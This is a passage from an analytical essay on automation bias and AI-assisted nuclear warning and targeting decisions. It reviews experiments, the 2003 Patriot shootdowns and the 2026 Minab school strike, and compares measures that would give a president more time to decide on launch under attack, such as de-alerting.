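The students with the aid did better overall, giving 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it. That would justify using the aid in most jobs, but a nuclear warning centre cannot judge an aid by its average score, because one bad error could outweigh thousands of small improvements.

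Skitka then tested whether a partner helps by comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner did not significantly change either figure.

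That experiment could have missed a modest benefit from having a partner, because it spread its 96 crews over twelve combinations of conditions, with eight crews in each. The participants were also students with a few minutes' practice. But each pair shared one display, as a president and a defence secretary would share one briefing. The pairs could also see the instruments that could have exposed the error, so a pair that sees only the AI's summary has less chance of catching a mistake.

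In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots flying a simulator in two-person crews still showed automation bias. NASA tested no solo pilots for comparison, so the study can't show whether having a second pilot prevented any of these errors.

Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce these errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. No training reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the crew study, links the bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort. Looking for something the machine did not report takes the most effort, which is a reason to worry more about software that hides readings than about software that raises false alarms.

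Holding people accountable is another common proposal. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of aircraft with computer displays different accountability demands, but the demands had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors. But this link comes from an analysis done afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that were not there. To find out whether officers checked a warning, a command should therefore log what they opened on their screens and not rely on interviews.

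### Who defers to AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. After five practice rounds, respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. In most rounds, they then saw a right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

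Respondents changed 23 per cent of their answers. The rate was presumably higher when the advice differed from their initial answer, since they had no reason to switch when it matched. Switching was sometimes right, so the figure measures the influence of the advice, not the rate of error.

People with a little knowledge of AI deferred most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores did so 18 per cent of the time.

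Identifying aircraft is closer to a warning officer's work than to a president's, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior staff who do it. They list studies of leaders and military personnel as future work. A second officer who knows the software's limits and can do the task without it should defer to it less, but the differences in the survey are only a few percentage points, so choosing the right people would reduce the problem without removing it.

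A 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that expertise and training only partly protect people from being misled by AI errors. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, 75 minutes to work through six written cases. The doctors could consult a chatbot's recommendations, and for half of the doctors the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The doctors had roughly twelve minutes per case, slightly more than a president would have in a surprise attack, and they had far more practice at diagnosis than any president has at judging missile warnings.

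Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects that automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge of AI systems and experience with them. That is plausible where users soon find out whether the software was right. Warning crews do find out about false alarms, but they have never experienced a mass attack. Years of correct results on test launches and satellites could make them trust the software more without teaching them how it would behave in a real one.

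### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested this practice in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check drugs once or twice while treating a simulated patient, and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Double checks caught the wrong vial every time, compared with 54 per cent for single checks, but caught the wrong dose only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent.

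Anyone can spot the wrong vial by reading the label, but a nurse has to redo the calculation to catch the wrong dose. Adding a second nurse improved detection of both errors, though with so few pairs the size of the benefit is uncertain, and two-thirds of double checks still missed the wrong dose. A false AI assessment is usually like the wrong dose, because nothing on the screen looks odd and someone has to rework the evidence to find the error.

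Results on real wards are less encouraging. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but the second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer beforehand. These checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The study was observational, so it cannot establish cause and effect, but it shows how easily the second person in a required check can end up just agreeing with the first.

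Nuclear crews practise more than most nurses and handle far fewer real cases, so the medical comparison applies best to how the check is done. A second person who starts from the raw information can add something that may be lost if they hear the answer first.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Messmer points out that operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and say the units' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the problem worse.

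According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its 2004 inquiry, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system that should have identified the plane as friendly did not work. The crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained mainly to recognise threats, with little preparation for false alarms.

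This case is the closest match to a nuclear warning, since a machine supplied a wrong label and frightened people had almost no time to test it. Patriot was rule-based automation, not modern AI, but that makes little difference to the operators' problem. A nuclear decision is larger in scale, and a Patriot crew can fire without asking a head of state. A nuclear warning crew has more layers of review above it, but they help only if someone in them has seen evidence beyond the label.

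### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action.

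A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because many worked in parallel and planners could have prepared targets beforehand. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control at such speeds (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

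On 28 February, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. Counts vary, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 deaths.

The evidence that the US was responsible is strong. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's first two damage assessments indicated within a week that it had hit the school. Leaders had not ordered the third assessment, a standard review of the intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. The Pentagon inquiry was still unpublished in October.

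Accounts of the cause rest largely on unnamed officials, but they agree that the target information was out of date. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, which the United States had classified as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note went unseen because the systems were not connected. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

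Accounts disagree about AI's role in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably human. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report and, despite its headline, lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) also summarizes the report, citing both outdated data and the use of Maven.

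Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Accounts of Claude's usual role conflict. The Decoder repeats reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times wrote that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The military's use of AI for targeting in this war is established, but the claims that AI recommended this school or that reliance on AI led people to miss the error remain allegations. No public evidence shows whether the strike would have happened without AI.

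Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times reports 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures describe an older version of the system and measure how well it identifies objects. The Minab error concerned what a building was used for, and software could have recognised the building correctly and still got its use wrong.

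David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. He is probably right, but a second approver would have added little, because anyone relying on the same outdated file would have made the same mistake. Someone with access to the analyst's note could have stopped the strike.

Central Command, which ran the war, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The new tools could help if they compare current images with old files or search databases the planners cannot see, but a tool that only checks a target against the file it came from would repeat the error faster.

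Nuclear targets usually get more review than the thousands of targets in a conventional air war. But an outdated label can go uncorrected through several reviews if each reviewer copies it from the one before, and a target drafted in an hour during a crisis would get fewer reviews.

### Epistemic capture

Automation bias concerns how people treat a particular output. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers "more insidious". This warning fits his earlier concern about conventional AI tools that shape commanders' beliefs.

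Suppose that for two years a language model has summarised most of what a command reads about a rival's nuclear doctrine, and that the model tends to describe every exercise as preparation for a first strike. Analysts write their own assessments with those summaries in mind, and commanders learn the rival's habits from the analysts. When an ambiguous exercise begins, everyone may check the latest AI output carefully and find that it fits what they already know, much of which came from the same model.

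Ordinary training against automation bias would not prevent this, because people are already checking the output. The problem is that the beliefs they check it against are no longer independent. The correlation between officers in the formula therefore rises even if they work in separate offices and never see the same screen.

Human institutions can produce the same effect without AI. Intelligence agencies have held mistaken beliefs for years, and a good model might expose some of those beliefs by finding evidence that analysts overlooked. The danger grows when many offices use one model and stop reading original sources. A command could check for this problem by asking an analyst, at random intervals, to support an important belief using only material that no AI system selected or summarised. If nobody can do this, the command should not count its offices' agreement as confirmation.

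Recent tests suggest that language models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack an answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly in the firm's factual test. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

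The test covers general-purpose models, not warning systems, and does not measure how well software recognises a missile. The percentages also leave out how many questions each model got right, so a model that guesses often may still make fewer errors in total. The results are relevant to the slower route, where an analyst asks a model about a foreign commander or an old exercise. The range from 4 to 59 per cent shows that the choice of model matters, and someone who reads only the finished assessment would not know which model the analyst used.

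### When AI writes the options

A leader can also defer to AI by choosing from a list that it wrote. Kimball (2026) worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative solutions. Software that generates options for striking targets, as Maven did in Iran, may not suggest phoning the other side.

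The black book already lists strike options, and AI might even widen the choice by finding a smaller attack that would achieve the same aim, or show that a listed option had become pointless. The objection is strongest for options that AI writes during a crisis, because planners and lawyers would have little time to examine them or notice what was missing.

A second person offers little protection against what the AI leaves out. If the defence secretary and the president both prefer option two to options one and three, their agreement provides no evidence about a fourth option that neither of them saw. In the crew experiment, pairs were no better than people working alone at noticing what the aid had left out.

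A simple remedy is for people to write part of the menu in advance and prevent the software from removing or reordering those entries. Besides waiting, every list could include contacting the adversary and protecting forces without attacking. Each strike option could also include the factual claim it most depends on, such as "assumes that twelve missiles are in flight", so that the person choosing can ask who has confirmed it.

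### Remedies and what they cost in minutes

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made 199 people think before accepting AI advice, for example by deciding first. People relied less on wrong advice than when the AI simply explained its answer, though they liked these designs least. Deciding first gives only partial protection, because everyone in the nine-country experiment also did so and many still switched their answers. The method suits a warning officer who can count detections on a direct sensor display, but it would not suit a president, who has no raw data to judge.

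The case for **giving the second person separate data** rests mainly on the arithmetic and on real cases. Direct sensor data exposed the false alarm of November 1979, and the Minab reviewers lacked a note stored in another system. No crew experiment described here gave the two people different data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Separate data is still the only remedy on this list that could reveal a reading the software had hidden, provided it reaches the second person without passing through that software.

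**An assigned dissenter** argues that the assessment is wrong. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that someone who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than someone playing the part. An assigned dissenter may therefore help less than a commander hopes, and colleagues can learn to ignore routine objections. The role is more useful if the dissenter has time to look for evidence, so it suits a slow crisis better.

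**Displayed uncertainty.** Horowitz and Kahn told some respondents that the AI had undergone extensive testing and others that it was still in testing. This changed how often respondents switched their answers after AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points. A general warning label therefore does little. A specific one, such as "cannot tell two missiles from twelve at this range", may work better because it gives the officer something to check, but that needs testing.

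The table also includes training about automation bias, the intervention that worked in the crew study. The times are rough estimates for a practised team, and a command would have to confirm them in exercises.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Surprise attack | Slow crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Wrong labels and false detections | 1–2 minutes | An hour or more |
| Separate data | Hidden readings and outdated files | Under 1 minute on a ready display; 2–3 by phone | Hours to days |
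| Assigned dissenter | Weak reasoning and narrow menus | 1–2 minutes | Several hours |
| Displayed uncertainty | Overstated confidence | Seconds | Minutes |
| Training on automation bias | Wrong instructions | None | None |

These checks could use up most of a decision window of under ten minutes if done one after another. A crew can combine the first two by having one officer read the AI's assessment while the other works from direct sensor data and records a count before hearing what the AI found. This adds a minute or less if both officers start at the same time. The dissenter's standard questions can be written into the checklist beforehand.

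The crew also needs a rule for disagreement. Independent officers catch more false warnings, but they also reject more true ones. If each officer wrongly rejected 5 per cent of real attacks, and either could veto a warning, an independent pair would block almost 10 per cent of them, and much of the "always" half of the always/never requirement would be lost. When the officers disagree, they should send both judgments up the chain with the reason for the difference, such as that the software counts twelve missiles but the officer reading the satellite data directly can find only two.

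## Lengthening the time to decide

When two officers disagree about a warning, the president needs time to find out who is right. In a surprise attack, the president has only what remains of the missiles' flight time after everyone else has done their work. Faster work can add a few minutes, but the president can gain hours only if the decision can wait until after the missiles land.

### Where thirty minutes go

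Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of rapid launch, worked out how the US system would use that time. The middle column of the table follows Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), and the right-hand column applies his durations to a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight.

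| Step | Land-based missile: minutes after launch | Submarine missile: minutes after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Crews make a first assessment | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | No time left |
| President gives the order and proves identity | 17–18 | 10–11 |
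| Pentagon sends the order | 18–20 | 11–13 |
| Crews authenticate it and prepare the missiles | 20–22 | 13–15 |
| Silo missiles leave, one after another | 22–27 | 15–20 |
| First enemy warheads explode | 27–30 | 15 |

In the submarine case, if the president gave the order as soon as the briefing ended, the first silo-based missiles would launch just as the first warhead landed. The silos are far inland, so warheads aimed at them might take a little longer to arrive than one aimed at Washington. Officials would also try to skip steps, and the checks are the easiest to skip. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably escape detection, which would leave no time to decide.

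The longest step before the president starts to deliberate is finding people and connecting them. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events.

### Why estimates run from two minutes to ten

Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have "at most 10 minutes", and his later timeline allows seven. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates differ mainly because people count from different starting points.

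On Blair's timeline, the president must decide by minute 17. That leaves 13 minutes if staff reach the president at minute 4, eight if they do so at minute 9, and seven after the briefing. But ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who waits until the end of that period has two minutes left. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is really under way, which is probably why his estimate is so low.

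Estimates also differ on the latest moment at which the president can decide. Blair reserves five minutes for the silo missiles to launch one after another. A president willing to lose the last missiles could decide a few minutes later, and Knight-Boyle's faster figures for sending and carrying out the order would add a minute or two to the time available.

Designers of any check on the warning should plan for the low estimate. The ten-minute figure includes time when the president is still hearing what may have happened, based on only one kind of sensor.

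### What faster assessment could return

AI can shorten only the steps that involve processing information. Crews take about three minutes over the first assessment, so software that did it instantly would save at most three minutes. The saving may be smaller because nobody can predict exactly where a missile will land until its engines stop, four to seven minutes after launch. Automation might also save a minute in formatting and sending the order. But software can't make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon, or get a sleeping president to the phone. A realistic total gain is one or two minutes, and the most to hope for is about four.

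Checking what the AI reported would take roughly as much time as the AI saved, leaving the president no extra time to decide. On the rough estimates given earlier, having an officer judge first, consulting separate data and hearing a dissenter would take three to seven minutes if done one after another, or two to three if officers worked in parallel. If a command skipped the checks, the president would have more time but would be relying on information that nobody had verified.

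Simple preparation could give the president more time. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to do this, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They recommended that senior advisers train for the emergency conference, and suggested a crisis handbook, more reliable connections and briefings in language that an elected official can follow. They did not estimate how many minutes these changes would save. But if practice cut the time for reaching people from five minutes to three, the president would gain two minutes, as much as from a fast AI assessment, and there would be nothing new to verify.

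Software that spotted preparations for an attack could give much more warning than software that assessed a launch. Chambers and colleagues want better detection of these preparations so that officials can start working on their options before any missile is launched. AI that searches satellite images for unusual activity might provide hours or days of notice. But its forecast would be harder to check than the detection of a launch, because the attack would not have happened yet and might never happen. A president who believed the forecast might also feel pressure to strike first. The extra time is safe only if leaders use it to gather advisers, disperse bombers and talk to the other side.

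### Letting the attack land first

The pressure to launch before impact comes almost entirely from silo missiles, which can only stay where they are or launch. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off without attacking anyone.

A president who is willing to lose the silo missiles does not have to decide by minute 17. By minute 30, warheads have either exploded or not, which shows whether the attack was real more reliably than any sensor or software could. The president can then take hours or days to decide how to respond. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy already allows the president to "ride out" an attack in this way, though the consequences would be catastrophic if the attack were real. Waiting would not cause that catastrophe, since launching the US missiles would not stop the warheads already on their way.

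Even the fastest US response relies partly on forces that survive the first explosions. In Blair's timeline, submarines start to fire between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers based in the United States attack eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

A short calculation shows how sure a president would need to be before launching on warning. Let p be the chance that the warning is true. Let V be the benefit of launching the silo missiles before they are destroyed, if the attack is real, and W the harm of launching them if it is not. Launching is better than waiting only if

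pV > (1 − p)W, which means p > W / (V + W)

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 20 times as bad as losing the silo missiles, the president should be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is real before launching. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent. In the earlier example of two sensors with shared faulty software, a report from both was only 9 per cent likely to be true, so launching on it would be wrong even if the two harms were equal. Submarines that can survive an attack reduce V, the country's loss from waiting, so a launch would require more certainty.

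These ratios are only illustrations, and no officer could calculate them in a crisis. The formula also leaves out deterrence. Readiness to launch quickly might prevent an attack, a benefit that comes before there is any warning to assess.

### What US policy says about launch under attack

The United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but, officially, does not rely on it. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), its last published account of employment guidance under President Biden, states that a credible response "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy". The guidance directed planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. It also kept the silo missiles on daily alert, which makes such a launch possible.

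The dispute over this posture goes back to the Cold War. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the physicist Richard Garwin thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official under President Reagan, attacked it in the Washington Post. As a candidate, George W. Bush called the quick-launch capability an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" in a May 2000 speech quoted by the National Security Archive. The Minuteman missiles nevertheless stayed on alert.

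*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) surveys the arguments of critics who allege that the United States has a policy of launch on warning in practice, whatever officials call it. Both sides have a point. No rule obliges the president to launch, but the procedures present him or her with strike options within about ten minutes, and a tired person could easily mistake that for a request to choose one.

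The current administration has been revising nuclear strategy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that in August he and the head of Strategic Command previewed a less formal review that will recommend more limited nuclear options. Until the Pentagon publishes a replacement, the 2024 wording is the clearest public guide to launch under attack.

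Colby also reportedly wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible. Kimball and Liang argue in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before US weapons can destroy theirs. If Kimball and Liang are right, dropping it could give leaders in Moscow and Beijing more time to decide. That would also benefit Americans, who could die if Russia or China launched on a false alarm.

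### The case for keeping a fast launch

Chambers and colleagues advise keeping the option of prompt launch. If Russian planners knew that the president would always wait, they could expect to destroy the silos, the bomber bases and the submarines in port, and might then hope that the United States would give in. The chance that the United States will launch hundreds of missiles within minutes undermines that plan. It also makes the American response harder to predict, which should discourage anyone who hopes to control the escalation.

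Much of the reply comes from the same study, which argues that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large part of the US arsenal unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines. Fast launch therefore further deters an attack that would already bring devastating retaliation. The unpredictability also carries a risk, because the haste that worries Russian planners is dangerous when the alarm is false.

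Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely. Crews have identified every past false alarm before it reached a presidential decision, and the system now has more safeguards. They worry more about a real war in which leaders with little time misread what the enemy has done or intends. These are fair points, but catching those false alarms depended on data arriving by separate routes, and a shared AI filter could remove that separation.

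They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a president is too unsure to act and the enemy launches a second wave that a prompt strike could have reduced. Waiting does increase that risk. The risk matters most against a small arsenal such as North Korea's, which a US strike might largely destroy. It matters much less against Russia or China, because enough of their forces could survive to retaliate.

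Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". The president orders retaliation during an apparent attack but sets a later hour for the military to carry it out. If the alarm proves false, the president cancels the order, and the cancellation should get through because no warhead has damaged the communications network. If the attack is real, the order stands even if the president is dead. Dumbacher expects the military to reject the idea because it weakens deterrence and reassures allies less. The silo missiles would still be lost, and there would need to be strict rules about who could change the order before the chosen hour. For a president who fears dying before being able to respond, a delayed order is safer than an immediate launch.

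### De-alerting, and doing without the silos

De-alerting means changing weapons or procedures so that a launch takes hours or days instead of minutes. For example, technicians could remove warheads from missiles or set a switch in each silo that a crew cannot reset remotely. An incoming missile would still arrive just as soon, but the president would have more time to decide because there would be no benefit in rushing the order.

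A president's promise to wait could fail if an adviser urged immediate action. De-alerted missiles would not be ready to launch, however persuasive the adviser was. Inspectors might also be able to confirm some of the physical changes made in de-alerting, but they could not confirm that a president intends to wait.

The main objection to removing warheads from missiles is that both sides may race to put them back in a crisis. Suppose both have removed their warheads, and satellite software reports trucks arriving at a rival's silos. The trucks may be there for maintenance, but a government that suspects its rival is rearming will probably start rearming too, and each side then has evidence that the other is preparing to fight. Whoever finishes first may be tempted to strike while the other's missiles are still unarmed.

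A race to put missiles back on alert is dangerous only if finishing first would let one side disarm the other. If the United States de-alerted its silo missiles but kept submarines at sea ready to fire, Russia would gain little by winning. This argument is weaker for countries that depend more on land-based missiles, and it would become weaker for everyone if AI made submarines and mobile launchers easy to find. Shanahan calls this prospect "especially destabilizing", because states that lost confidence in their ability to retaliate would have more reason to strike first. AI could thus save a few minutes in the warning centre while undermining the forces that allow a president to wait for hours.

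Retiring the silo missiles would remove the deadline permanently. Former officials and strategists have called for this, but critics answer that the silos force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads on remote parts of the country. Without them, an enemy could concentrate on a few submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts. Congress would also have to abandon a replacement programme it is already funding. Putting the missiles on trucks or trains instead would make them harder to hit, but it would be expensive and expose them to the same AI-assisted tracking.

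### Making it safe to wait

A president may be willing to lose silo missiles but not the ability to give orders. A missile launched from a submarine could destroy Washington while land-based missiles were still in flight. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair stresses the "acute vulnerability" of the command system. A promise to wait assumes that the country can survive an attack on its leadership, but if Blair is right, the promise might invite that attack.

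Chambers and colleagues, who disagree with Blair about launch on warning, reach a similar conclusion about communications. They want the United States to ensure that no weakness in NC3 could tempt an enemy to strike or push a president to launch. The measures include backup command posts, aircraft that can send orders, and links that survive explosions and cyberattack. A president's successor must also be able to find out quickly that he or she is now in charge and prove it to the crews.

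With these measures, the president could use the hours after impact to decide, although they add no time to Blair's timeline. The work can go ahead without first settling the argument over launch on warning. The Pentagon can do much of it with money from Congress, though new satellites and aircraft take years. Outsiders can't judge how far the work has progressed, because the weaknesses are secret.

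Advance notice of a missile test gives warning crews information before the time to decide begins. If a rival has announced a launch, the crew can compare its time, place and direction with what the sensors show. The notice is evidence that does not depend on the warning software. The 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket showed that the notice must reach the radar crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats such notices and crisis hotlines as less formal than arms control, and governments can agree on them more easily. Russian officials have said they remain committed to launch notifications and crisis communication with the United States. The Congressional Research Service also says that China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026.

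A hotline is less useful once missiles appear to be flying, because someone has to answer, translate and find a person who knows the facts, and an attacker would deny the attack. But radar can check a rival's claim that one rocket left a particular site and will fall in a particular stretch of ocean. Such a claim could help with a single unexplained launch, where waiting carries little risk anyway.

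The table compares these measures. The times are rough estimates for a surprise attack unless the entry says otherwise.

| Measure | Time gained | Main cost or risk | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI assessment | 1–2 minutes; 4 at most | Checks on the output use up the gain | Military commands |
| Practised conference calls | Perhaps 2 minutes | Senior officials' time | White House and Pentagon |
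| AI detection of attack preparations | Hours to days, if there are signs to detect | False forecasts; pressure to strike first | Intelligence agencies |
| Ending launch on warning | Hours to days | Loss of silo missiles; possibly weaker deterrence | President |
| "Decide under attack" | Hours in which to cancel | Loss of silo missiles; complicated rules | President and Strategic Command |
| De-alerting silo missiles | Hours to days | Race to re-alert; hard to verify | President; rivals too, if mutual |
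| Retiring silo missiles | Removes their deadline | Fewer targets for an enemy to cover | President and Congress |
| Making missiles mobile | Hours to days | High cost; AI-assisted tracking | Pentagon and Congress |
| Hardening communications | None directly, but makes waiting safer | Money and years of work | Pentagon and Congress |
| Launch notifications | Hours or days of notice before a test | Useless if nobody tells the crews | Both governments |
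| Hotlines | Minutes, for a small launch | Rival may lie or not answer | Both governments |

The most effective measure is a decision not to launch on warning, which the president could make without a treaty or new equipment. That decision would be easiest to defend if the Pentagon strengthened communications first. De-alerting could then make the policy harder to abandon in a panic, but de-alerting depends more on what Russia and China do.

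### Who would use the minutes that AI saves

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the dispute over whether AI will give leaders more or less time to decide. Some scholars expect AI to provide earlier and more accurate warning, so that leaders can consider their response carefully. Others expect machines to act so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene.

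The fear that rivals will cancel out the gain by acting faster is only partly justified for a surprise attack, because AI does not make a ballistic missile fly faster. A rival could shorten the warning time by moving submarines closer, but it could do so without AI. The greater risk remains that the president's own staff will use up the time saved. If they presented the strike options two minutes earlier, they might also expect an answer two minutes earlier, which would leave the president no extra time to decide.

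Infrared satellites are a precedent for earlier warning that creates a deadline. By Blair's figures, they detect a launch about nine minutes before radar does. With radar alone, the crews' assessment, the calls and the briefing would last until about minute 19, and the silo missiles could not all leave before minute 29, when warheads might already be landing. Earlier warning made launch on warning practical, which gave the president a deadline that would not have existed if he had had to wait. China may now be moving toward launch on warning too. bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (2026) cites outside analysts who think China's faster warning and command systems could support it for the country's silo missiles.

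Rivals' speed matters more in a war that lasts for days. Chambers and colleagues expect that after a limited nuclear attack on an ally, the president would feel pressure to respond within hours or days, though there would be no fixed deadline. If software lets both sides draft new strikes in an hour instead of a day, each may fear that the other will move first and so feel safe for less time, even though the time physically available hasn't changed. Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

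In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes using AI in these slower decisions. Models would estimate how an adversary would react to each option, and people would make the decision. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in reply, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii.

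Such a model could help planners notice a reaction they had overlooked, and it might do in an hour what a staff exercise does in a week. Its percentages are less reliable, because there have been too few crises of this kind to show whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. A president who treated 10 and 2 per cent as measurements could take a risk of unknown size. Planners would do better to use the time saved to test the model's assumptions than to strike sooner.

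If a command wants the president to keep the minutes that AI saves, it has to write this into its procedures. It could forbid staff to present strike options until the radars that should have seen the missiles have reported, even if the software finishes earlier. On Blair's timeline, that would move the options from minute 9 to as late as minute 15, leaving only two minutes to choose among them. The rule would therefore be a poor fit for launch on warning, but it would work well with a policy of waiting.

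### Perimeter and the automated threat

Soviet leaders faced the same problem and tried to solve it with Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system described earlier. Their deaths would no longer prevent retaliation, so they could wait for better information.

Perimeter is only partly automatic. Leaders first have to switch it on. Its sensors then look for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership and, as Depp and Scharre describe it, waits a set time for a signal. If none comes, it gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

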